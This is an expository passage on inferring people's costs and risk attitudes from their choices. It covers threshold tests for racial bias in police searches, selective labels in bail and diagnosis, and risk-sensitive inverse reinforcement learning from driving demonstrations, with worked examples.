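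In the second extension, the analyst has only a list of possibilities for what the doctor ignores, and so must infer both c and which information the doctor uses. The required number of decisions grows with 1/ε², which is 2,500 for ε = 0.02, and with the variety of rules the doctor might be following. If the doctor relies on only a few items of information out of many, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of items available.

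The second extension also assumes that, for each alternative set of information, the number of disagreements between the doctor's decisions and the rule that best reproduces them does not jump when c changes slightly. Otherwise, a doctor with one value of c could be indistinguishable from a doctor who has another value and uses different information. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this makes c impossible to identify.

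They also considered a looser assumption, that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible. This is more realistic, but more than one value of c can then fit the decisions, even with unlimited data. Their positive results therefore depend on assuming that people make only certain kinds of mistake. Neither extension covers a doctor who uses all the evidence but overestimates every risk.

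### Beliefs and costs

Inverse decision theory requires the probabilities that the person acted on, but the analyst usually has only the probabilities that the records support. Suppose two people both assign a loss of 10 to waiting. The first has correct beliefs and assigns a loss of 100,000 to harm, so by the D/K rule they act when the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The second assigns a loss of 50,000 to harm but believes every probability of harm is twice its true value. They act when they believe the risk is at most 1 in 5,000, which is when the true risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The two people behave identically in every situation, so no number of observed choices can distinguish them.

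The difference matters when an AI system supplies better probabilities. If both people believe the system's figures, the first will continue to stop at 1 in 10,000, but the second will start accepting risks of up to 1 in 5,000. A system that acts for the second person must either copy their past behaviour or apply their threshold of 1 in 5,000 to accurate probabilities.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment that gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the case. An analyst who assumed that the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly could mistake these errors for unusual views about how harmful a miss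 or a false alarm would be.

One remedy is to ask for the probability as well as the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with four language models and four kinds of medical case, such as possible diabetes and fever in children. Each model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In response to a separate prompt, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. The researchers then used a logistic choice model to estimate the relative weights that each language model's decisions gave to a false alarm, a miss and a deferral.

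The estimated costs, combined with the models' stated probabilities, predicted 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. Costs that the models reported predicted only 24% to 60%. The estimates changed little when Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities. But random errors are a mild test, because a consistent error, such as exaggerating every probability, would shift the estimated costs.

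Stating a probability can also change the decision. When Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less often, even when the figure was the model's own earlier estimate. The change was large enough to alter the estimated costs. The researchers avoided this in their main analysis by asking for the probability and the decision separately. That is harder with people, since a doctor who has just written down "30%" will remember it when deciding on treatment.

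Recorded outcomes provide another check. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome doesn't prove a decision was good, because luck plays a part. Luck averages out over many cases, so if 200 of 1,000 similar patients turned out to be having a heart attack, the risk was about 20%. An analyst can use such frequencies to find the actual risk at which a person switches. But both people in the example above switch at 1 in 10,000, so the analyst cannot tell from outcomes which of them exaggerates risk. To infer from the threshold how bad the person considers each kind of mistake, the analyst still has to assume that the person's beliefs match the frequencies.

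### Infra-marginality

Economists have long used outcomes to look for discrimination, which they define as applying different thresholds to different groups. In Gary Becker's outcome test, the analyst compares how often decisions succeed for each group. If police searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the test suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

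Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how the outcome test can mislead. Suppose that some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell these types apart and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. The outcome test suggests discrimination against black drivers, although officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

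This problem is called infra-marginality. The success rate is an average over everyone officers search, and most of those people may be well above the threshold. The average accepted gap is misleading for the same reason. The threshold in this example also can't be determined exactly, because any value above 1% and up to 50% would lead to the same searches.

Comparing how often officers search each group doesn't reveal their thresholds either. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. These figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, but they fit a threshold of 25% for blue drivers equally well if blue drivers' risks vary more. The same data are therefore consistent with discrimination against either group.

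### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. Their model describes each traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer judges the probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. Across drivers of race r stopped by department d, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One parameter sets its mean and another sets how much drivers differ.
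2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the threshold that the department applies to drivers of that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of drivers with p above t, and the success rate is the average p among them. The model doesn't need to include everything the officer noticed, such as nervousness or a smell of drugs, because the distribution of p already reflects it.

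Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the two parameters of the risk distribution and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues make the problem identifiable by restricting how risk can vary. Average risk depends on a race effect and a department effect, which add on a log-odds scale. The spread of risk depends on a second pair of effects, which multiply. The thresholds can differ for every combination.

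With four racial groups and 100 departments, the restriction reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. The model also uses partial pooling, so estimates for departments with few stops draw on data from the others. But the restriction is a substantial assumption, because it implies that the ratio between stopped black drivers' odds of carrying contraband and stopped white drivers' odds is the same in every town.

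### Searches in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. Officers carried out a search in 4.1% of stops and found contraband in 29% of those searches. The last column gives 95% intervals for the estimated thresholds.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold | Interval |
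|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Searches of black drivers succeeded almost as often as searches of white drivers, but the estimated threshold for searching black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. Comparing only success rates would therefore greatly understate the gap between thresholds.

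In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Police searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and the searches succeeded 16% and 13% of the time. The outcome test therefore suggests discrimination against white drivers, but the threshold test puts the threshold at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against black drivers. In the fitted model, a black driver was four times as likely as a white driver to have a risk above 20%, which raises the success rate for black drivers even with a lower threshold. One possible reason, according to Simoiu and colleagues, is that stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband.

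The model reproduced the observed rates well, with typical errors of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 for success rates. A good fit alone cannot confirm the thresholds, because different thresholds can fit the same rates, as in the example of the red and blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues therefore ran several other checks. They divided the data by year, time of day, age and gender, and found lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers every time. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the estimated thresholds were nearly equal, as they should be.

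They also examined searches for which the officer recorded "probable cause", a stricter legal standard, and excluded those that might have happened because the driver was on probation. The estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. The gap between white and black drivers remained, but the threshold for white drivers rose from 15% to 40%. The test seems better at comparing groups than at measuring the level of risk at which officers act, which an AI system needs to know if it has to apply a threshold.

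Inconsistent decisions can also affect the estimated level of a threshold. Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, and the estimates stayed fairly stable. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports a similar check on New York police decisions to frisk pedestrians for weapons. The estimated thresholds fell steadily as noise increased, though the gap between white people and minorities persisted. The paper mainly contributes a new family of risk distributions, which reduced the computing time for frisk decisions from nearly two hours to under a minute.

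Other explanations for the gap remain. The North Carolina records don't include what officers suspected, and officers may reasonably search for a gun at a lower probability than for marijuana. Thresholds may also differ between neighbourhoods within a department. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) also found, in state patrol records, a lower threshold for searching black and Hispanic drivers, so the pattern is not limited to North Carolina's local police.

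The model also assumes that officers judge risk accurately, so that 20% of the drivers they think have a 20% chance of carrying contraband are carrying it. If officers overestimated the risk for black drivers, they would search them at a lower actual risk, and the estimated threshold for black drivers would be lower even if officers required the same perceived probability for everyone. Black drivers would still be searched on weaker grounds, but giving officers accurate information about risk might then reduce the disparity.

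### Thresholds under changing conditions

Researchers can also make thresholds identifiable by observing the same group under two conditions. If the group's risks stay the same while the threshold changes, the four unknowns are the two parameters of its risk distribution and the two thresholds. The search rate and success rate under each condition provide four observations.

Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, applied this idea to police stops in daylight and darkness. Officers find it harder to see a person's race after dark, so a change in their behaviour may indicate bias. To make the conditions comparable, Yuan and Ye kept only stops at times of day that are light for part of the year and dark for the rest. This left 146,491 of about 723,000 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 of people they suspected of carrying a weapon.

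The ordinary threshold test gave very different risk distributions when run separately on daytime and nighttime stops. That is implausible if the same kinds of people were on the street. The new test gives each racial group in a precinct one risk distribution for both day and night, and requires the threshold at night to be no higher than the threshold by day.

This second requirement is harder to justify. Yuan and Ye argue that officers who cannot see well settle for weaker evidence, but poor visibility might instead make them more hesitant. Lower thresholds at night can also widen the gap between racial groups, although Yuan and Ye claim they must narrow it. If the thresholds for two groups fall from 10% and 8% to 9% and 4%, the gap grows from 2 points to 5.

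In a simulation of 50 precincts, the new test found more of the truly biased precincts than the ordinary test, without false alarms, but it estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the ordinary test's better estimates to overfitting, because that test got the risk distributions wrong. However, its estimates were still closer to the true thresholds, which were known in the simulation. The simulation also followed the new test's assumptions exactly, with constant risks and lower thresholds at night, so it doesn't show how the test performs when those assumptions fail.

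The New York results give some reason for doubt. In one brightly lit precinct, where night makes little difference to visibility, the estimated bias still fell substantially after dark. Yuan and Ye suggest that policing practices changed. If so, day and night differed in more than visibility, and the people officers encountered may also have differed.

### Skill and thresholds

Two professionals who weigh the possible errors in the same way may make different decisions because one reads the evidence better. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this among radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospitals assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random, so differences between patients could not explain differences in diagnosis rates.

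If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. For example, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 100 patients, 90 of whom have it, and misses 10 cases. If the second is equally skilled but has a lower threshold, they might diagnose it in 150 patients and miss only 5 cases. If they miss 20 cases despite making 150 diagnoses, a lower threshold cannot fully explain the difference, and they must also be worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones.

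Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. They estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. They also estimated that radiologists considered a miss worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones compensated by diagnosing pneumonia on weaker evidence.

An AI system that looked only at diagnosis rates would mistake much of this difference in skill for a difference in attitudes to risk. Requiring every radiologist to use the same cutoff could also do harm, because less skilled radiologists would lose their margin of safety and miss more cases. According to the study's model, policies that improve skill work better than uniform guidelines.

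### Missing outcomes

Often an outcome is recorded only if someone made a particular decision. A judge who detains a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its main example of this problem, which computer scientists call selective labels. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a study of a diagnostic test can be misleading if only some patients receive the definitive test for the disease.

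Missing outcomes make it hard to calculate the probabilities that inverse decision theory requires. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. After talking to them, the judge releases 80, of whom 8 fail to appear. A model trained on the released defendants would put the risk at 10% for everyone with that record. But the judge may have noticed something about the other 20, such as a plan to leave the state. The true risk for the whole group could be from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of those 20 would have failed to appear.

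*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the related problem of whether an algorithm could make better decisions than people. If a judge deciding whom to release knows more than the records contain, the data generally give only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same record, the judge's choice is unrelated to the outcome, and that people with every kind of record have some chance of release. The first assumption is least plausible for experienced professionals, whose main advantage may be that they notice things the records omit.

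Comparing decision makers can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to two judges. The strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 3 of them fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 90, and 12 fail to appear. The extra 30 releases led to 9 extra failures, so defendants whom only the lenient judge would release have a risk of about 30%. This is the average risk of people whose risk falls between the two judges' thresholds, so it avoids infra-marginality.

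The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge would. If the judges also differ in skill, as the radiologists did, each may release some people whom the other would detain. The difference between their results then no longer comes from a single group of borderline cases, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. The study evaluates predictions against actual outcomes where these are certain and against experts' guesses where they are not. It treats the guesses as imperfect and keeps the two groups of patients separate. Guesses are a particular problem for estimating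 thresholds because an expert who overestimated a risk when deciding may overestimate it again when guessing the outcome.

Some records omit the cases in which the professional decided not to act. Police officers, for example, record the pedestrians they stop but not the ones they let pass, so Pierson and colleagues had to estimate whom New York officers had encountered. They assumed that officers were equally likely to meet anyone living in a precinct and took each precinct's racial composition from the census. They then tested the assumption by varying the share of white people from half to double the census figure. The estimated threshold for stopping someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people, 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic people, and 0.8% and 1.2% for black people. The estimates were stable partly because the success rate of stops, which was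 much higher for white people, does not depend on who else was on the street.

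## Demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning that allows for risk attitudes

A driver's attitude to risk shows in how far they stay behind the car in front and how early they brake. They rarely make a single yes-or-no decision that an analyst could record, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can use their driving as evidence because it infers costs from whole sequences of actions. However, most versions of IRL assume that people minimise their average cost, which is not true of cautious people.

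### How standard IRL misreads caution

Suppose the car ahead has a 70% chance of carrying on, a 20% chance of braking gently and a 10% chance of braking hard. For a driver who follows closely, these outcomes carry penalties of 0, 10 and 100, which average 12. Dropping back carries a certain penalty of 15. A driver who minimises the average penalty will follow closely, but a more cautious driver with the same penalties will drop back.

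An analyst using standard IRL knows the probabilities, so they have to explain the cautious choice by adjusting the costs. If hard braking costs K, dropping back has the lower average cost only when 2 + 0.1K is more than 15. The analyst therefore concludes that K is above 130, although it is actually 100.

On this road the mistake does no harm, since the model still predicts that the driver will drop back. But suppose the driver later faces a bump that is certain to cost 100, and can avoid it only by swerving onto the verge at a certain cost of 120. Because both costs are certain, the driver's caution about uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. They accept the bump, but the analyst's model predicts that they will swerve.

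### Coherent risk measures and CVaR

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, replaced the average with a coherent risk measure. This is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number and satisfies four axioms, which come from a 1999 paper on finance:

- If one option never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no greater.
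- Adding a certain cost of 5 to every outcome adds 5 to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two uncertain costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never makes things worse.

The average cost and the worst-case cost both satisfy all four axioms. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) covers the range between them. CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For the driver who follows closely, the worst 20% of cases consist of all the hard braking and half of the gentle braking, so CVaR at 20% is (100 + 10)/2 = 55. CVaR at 50% is 24, and at 100% it is the average cost of 12. At 10% or below, it is the worst-case cost of 100.

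A driver who judges options by CVaR will drop back when the CVaR of following closely exceeds 15, which happens at every level α below 80%. Seeing the driver drop back therefore puts an upper bound of 80% on α, much as seeing a driver refuse a gap in traffic puts a lower bound on that driver's critical gap.

CVaR also changes the D/K rule, in which D is the cost of waiting and K the cost of the harm. If the probability of harm p is below α, the risk of acting is pK/α, so the person acts when

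p < αD/K.

With D = 10 and K = 100,000, the threshold falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for someone who looks only at the worst 10% of cases.

### A worst case over distorted probabilities

According to a theorem from the same 1999 paper, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case average. The person behaves as if they had a set P of possible probability distributions and judged each option by the distribution in P that makes it look worst:

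risk of Z = the largest value of q₁Z₁ + q₂Z₂ + … + qₙZₙ for any q in P.

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the costs of the n possible outcomes and q₁ to qₙ are their probabilities. Singh and colleagues call P the risk envelope. If P contains only the true probabilities, the person minimises average cost. If it contains every possible distribution, the person considers only the worst case.

For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains every distribution that multiplies each true probability by at most 1/α. At α = 50%, the driver can at most double the probability of hard braking to 20% and of gentle braking to 40%, which leaves 40% for carrying on. The average cost is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 24, the same as before.

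The envelope can also represent people who dislike unknown probabilities. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins $10 instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices. But if a person's envelope runs from 40% to 60% red, the worst case for either colour is a 40% chance of winning. A draw from the second urn is then worth $4 to that person whichever colour wins, compared with $5 for a draw from the first.

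An envelope doesn't show whether a person gives an outcome so much weight because they are cautious or because they believe it is likely. Inverse decision theory has the same limitation.

### How each action narrows the envelope

The analyst starts by allowing every possible distribution, and each observed action rules some out. Suppose the car ahead will either brake or carry on, and a driver chooses to drop back by u metres. The penalty for dropping back is u² if the car ahead carries on, and the penalty for being too close is (10 − u)² if it brakes. The driver drops back 4 metres.

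The analyst first finds the braking probability v at which dropping back 4 metres would minimise average cost. At the minimum, a small change in u makes no difference to the average, so 4(1 − v) = 6v and v = 0.4. The average cost is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24. Singh and colleagues prove that the driver's worst-case average cost cannot exceed 24. Every probability in the envelope must therefore give an average cost of 24 or less, which rules out probabilities above 0.4. If the leader really brakes 30% of the time, a driver who minimised average cost would have dropped back only 3 metres.

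This choice gives no information about the lower end of the envelope. To find the lower end, the analyst needs a situation in which the driver would lose more if the leader carried on than if it braked.

With more possible outcomes, many distributions may be consistent with the action. A linear program, a standard method for finding the largest value of a sum under linear restrictions, finds the one that gives the action the highest average cost. The analyst then discards every distribution that would give the action a higher average cost than this maximum. When Singh and colleagues tested this on simulated decisions with three possible outcomes, about 20 decisions were enough to recover the envelope closely.

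They also proved that, with enough observations, the method will predict a person's actions exactly. The proof requires that the costs are known and curve upwards, as u² does, and that the person always chooses optimally. The analyst may still not recover the envelope itself, since two envelopes may lead to the same actions.

When the costs are also unknown, the analyst describes them as a weighted sum of features, such as being too close or too far back, with weights that add up to 1. The equations then contain products of probabilities and weights, and treating each product as a separate unknown keeps the problem linear. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the products 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. Adding the two products that contain the first probability recovers 0.6, and adding the two that contain the first weight recovers 0.7. In practice the recovery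 is only approximate, because the linear program may return four numbers that are not products of any probabilities and weights that each add up to 1.

These cuts are permanent. If the driver in the example once drops back only 2 metres, the analyst rules out every probability of braking above 0.2, and later caution does not restore them. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, the first version of this work by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, describes the opposite error. If a cautious person becomes risk-neutral halfway through the demonstrations, the method still classifies them as cautious.

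### Ten drivers behind an erratic leader

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people who used a joystick to follow a simulated car. Every two seconds, the lead car made one of five movements, selected at random. It slowed down only 2.5% of the time, and participants did not know the probabilities. An on-screen timer counted down to each change. Some participants dropped back just before each change and then moved closer again, while others stayed close throughout.

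The researchers fitted the risk-sensitive model and a risk-neutral model to one minute of each person's driving, then used both to predict the next minute. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for eight of the ten participants, and its error was 26% lower for the most cautious. But for participant 9, its error was more than twice the risk-neutral model's. Across all ten participants, the average error was almost the same, at 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one. Without participant 9, the averages were 5.2 and 6.0.

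The model failed for Participant 9 because their envelope still contained almost every possible distribution, so it treated them as someone who prepares for the worst. Any method that starts with all distributions and removes some will make people look too cautious when it has little data. Starting from a typical person's envelope, as partial pooling would, should reduce this error.

Singh and colleagues repeated the test with ten people in a more realistic driving simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. They told participants to follow the leader as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

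Linear programming becomes impractical when drivers plan several moves ahead, so Singh and colleagues fitted this model by maximum likelihood. The envelope had adjustable upper and lower limits on the probability of each of the four manoeuvres. The model assumed that drivers look two manoeuvres ahead and usually choose the action with the lowest risk. This allows for some inconsistency in drivers' choices, but the estimated envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one.

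The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. For speed relative to the leader, its predictions ranged from 0.3% worse to 23.1% better. The risk-sensitive model has more adjustable parameters, but the comparison used driving data that neither model was trained on, so the extra flexibility alone can't explain the gains.

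The largest improvement was for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. In this person's envelope, the probability that the leader would slow down ranged from about 50% to 85%, compared with the true 30%. When the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the participant would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the distance would shrink further. When the cars were far apart, the risk-sensitive model sometimes predicted braking too early.

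Participant 5 is harder to interpret. The envelope assigned a very low probability to the leader slowing down and a wide range of probabilities to it accelerating, yet this participant often braked in advance. Singh and colleagues attribute the braking to uncertainty about acceleration, but someone worried that the leader might speed away would have little reason to brake. Errors in the estimated costs and the envelope may have offset each other.

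The cost weights give mixed support to the idea that standard IRL mistakes caution for unusual costs. For participant 5, the weight on being too close was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive one, as the idea predicts. For the very cautious participant 2, the weight was lower in the risk-neutral model, at 0.05 compared with 0.09. The risk-neutral model predicted this person's driving poorly, and it didn't explain their caution by exaggerating the cost of being too close.

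The leader's manoeuvres had the same probabilities in training and testing, so the experiment didn't check whether the estimates still hold when the leader behaves differently. Getting estimates that do is the main reason to separate costs from risk attitude. Nobody could be hurt in the driving game, so the envelopes may not describe how people drive on real roads.

### Prospect theory and other value functions

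A coherent risk measure cannot represent people who treat losses differently from gains, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option it ranks first. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, measures outcomes from a reference point, such as what a person already has or expects. In a common version, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Someone with these values would need to stand to win about $251 on a coin flip to offset the chance of losing $100. In the theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities.

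In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) took the rewards as known and estimated the shape of the value function, including how strongly a person dislikes losses and how sharply the function curves for gains and for losses. They tested their method on simulated agents crossing a grid, where each move had a 7% chance of going in the wrong direction.

The method worked well when the analyst assumed the right kind of value function. In a harder test, where the agents followed prospect theory, Ratliff and Mazumdar compared the learned choice probabilities with the true ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.015 when the analyst also assumed prospect theory and 0.054 when the analyst assumed an exponential value function. An exponential curve bends in only one direction, so it cannot describe someone who avoids risk with gains but seeks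 it with losses. Both models still predicted the agent's most likely path, so correctly predicting someone's usual behaviour doesn't confirm the model of their risk attitude.

A second test used Uber's prices and travel times in Washington, D.C., to simulate passengers who could take a ride now or wait for the price to change. The close match between these simulated passengers' true and estimated choices therefore shows only that the algorithm works when people follow its model.

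Kwon and colleagues (2020) tested prospect theory with real participants in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Robots often model people as usually choosing the option with the highest average reward, with random errors. But many people prefer a guaranteed $100 to an 80% chance of $130, which is worth $104 on average. A model based on prospect theory predicted such choices better than the random-error model, and robots using the prospect theory model worked with people more safely and efficiently.

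Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, examined what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that people judge an action by the average of its possible outcomes. A simulated robot moved among pedestrians, and simulated users compared its possible actions, each with 50 possible outcomes. Some users averaged the outcomes, while others followed prospect theory and gave a 1% chance a weight of roughly 6 to 12%.

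For users who followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed averaging continued to choose worse actions even as it received more comparisons. A learner that estimated the users' risk attitudes along with their rewards kept improving. For users who averaged, the simpler learner did better because the other had to estimate quantities it didn't need. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner distorts the rewards to explain risk-sensitive choices. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers measured the quality of the chosen actions and did not report how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones.

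### Learning a utility function

People may also take more risk when they already have more money. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to choose the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already earned €1,000. A coherent risk measure cannot explain this, because adding €1,000 to every outcome does not change how it ranks the two options.

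A person with nothing may prefer a certain €50 to a 50% chance of €150, but prefer the gamble once they have earned €1,000. A utility function over total earnings can explain this change. Suppose the utility of €x is √x. For someone with nothing, the certain €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble an average utility of 6.12. For someone with €1,000, the figures are 32.40 and 32.77, so the gamble is better. Standard IRL usually assumes that a person's action depends only on their current situation. To observe this pattern, the analyst must also track what the person has earned.

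Lazzati and Metelli take the rewards as known and learn the utility function. They show that behaviour in one environment usually leaves many utility functions possible. If we set the utility of €0 at 0 and the utility of €150 at 1, a person who chooses a certain €50 over a 50% chance of €150 shows only that the utility of €50 is at least 0.5. If the same person chooses the gamble in another environment, where the chance is 70%, the utility of €50 is between 0.5 and 0.7. The data are again interval-censored, and each new probability can narrow the interval.

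The remaining uncertainty matters when an AI system has to predict behaviour in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same demonstrations equally well but predict different actions once the probabilities or rewards change. They recommend using demonstrations from several environments. They leave the harder problem of learning the rewards and the utility function together for later work.

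The methods differ in what the analyst has to supply.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Features that make up the cost | Cost weights and risk envelope |
| Singh and colleagues | Cost features and general shape of the envelope | Cost weights and size of the envelope |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Rewards and type of value function | Shape of the value function |
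| Tung and colleagues | Outcome features and form of prospect theory | Reward weights and risk attitude |
| Lazzati and Metelli | Rewards | Utility function |

### Separating costs from risk attitude

Attitudes to risk affect behaviour only when something is uncertain, so decisions made under certainty can reveal a person's costs separately from their risk attitude. In their joystick experiment, Majumdar and colleagues estimated each person's costs from the moments just after the leader had changed speed, when the driver knew what the leader would do for almost two seconds. They then estimated the envelope from the moments just before a change. This works only if the analyst knows when the person feels certain, which is harder in ordinary traffic because there is no on-screen timer like the one in the experiment.

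Without such moments, it can be impossible to separate a driver's costs from their attitude to risk. Suppose one driver assigns a cost of 100 to a collision and judges options by CVaR at 50%, while another assigns a cost of 200 and minimises the average cost. As long as the probability of collision p is below 50%, both value the risk at 200p. They will make the same choice between that risk and any certain delay, so we can't distinguish them by observing more ordinary driving.

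The distinction doesn't matter for a system that only decides which small risks to take for these drivers, because both have the same risk threshold. It matters when harm is likely. Suppose the drivers must choose between a 70% chance of collision and a guaranteed cost of 120. The first treats the risk as equivalent to a cost of 100 and accepts it, while the second treats it as equivalent to a cost of 140 and chooses the guaranteed cost.

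The same ambiguity affects methods that learn from video. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers which places are risky from the areas people avoid and the detours they take. A person who walks around a wet floor may think a fall is likely, expect it to be unusually harmful, or just be cautious.

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, asked when an analyst who can design the choices can separate a person's costs from their attitude to risk. This is impossible if every outcome has one of only two costs, because everyone, however cautious, chooses the option with the lower probability of the higher cost. With three or more costs, Cheng and colleagues prove that for any two candidate descriptions of a person, some question exists for which the two descriptions predict different choices. The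 result covers a broad family of coherent risk measures that includes CVaR.

For example, someone might be asked to choose between a 50% chance of losing 50 and a 15% chance of losing 100. A person who uses CVaR at 20% values these risks at 50 and 75 and chooses the smaller loss. A person who uses CVaR at 50% values them at 50 and 30 and chooses the larger but less likely loss. A choice between an 8% chance of losing 50 and a 5% chance of losing 100 would not distinguish them, because both would prefer the smaller loss. The most useful questions may therefore involve losses that are more likely than the ones people usually face.

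Cheng and colleagues start with a list of candidates, each combining costs with a risk attitude. After each answer, they calculate every candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one, according to that candidate's costs and attitude. A candidate's probability is proportional to

exp(−k × total regret),

where k controls how quickly the analyst learns. If the person in the example chooses the smaller loss, the regret is zero for the candidate with CVaR at 20% and 20 for the candidate with CVaR at 50%. With k = 0.1, the second candidate then has about 14% of the first one's probability. The next question is the one that best separates the two leading candidates.

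Even random questions will eventually identify the right candidate, but in simulations the chosen questions did so much faster. The proof assumes that the right candidate is on the list and that the person always answers in line with their true attitude, but people sometimes switch back and forth on a price list. Using regret instead of eliminating candidates may help, since a slightly wrong answer then lowers the right candidate's probability only slightly, but Cheng and colleagues did not establish how well this works.

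A robot that shares a task with a person can vary the situation through its own actions. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed a leading car that favours manoeuvres likely to reveal a part of the follower's envelope that earlier actions have not tested. In six simulated systems, with 30 runs each, these manoeuvres reduced prediction errors sooner than random ones, and the results varied less between runs. On a real road, a car should not brake just to find out how the driver behind will respond.

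Chen and colleagues also had people follow a leading car in a driving simulator, but the leader chose its manoeuvres at random. The researchers only checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the informative ones. In their example, a driver kept up speed while closing in on the leader, and this one episode determined most of the estimated envelope. At that point, the method would have favoured acceleration by the leader, with a probability of 42%.

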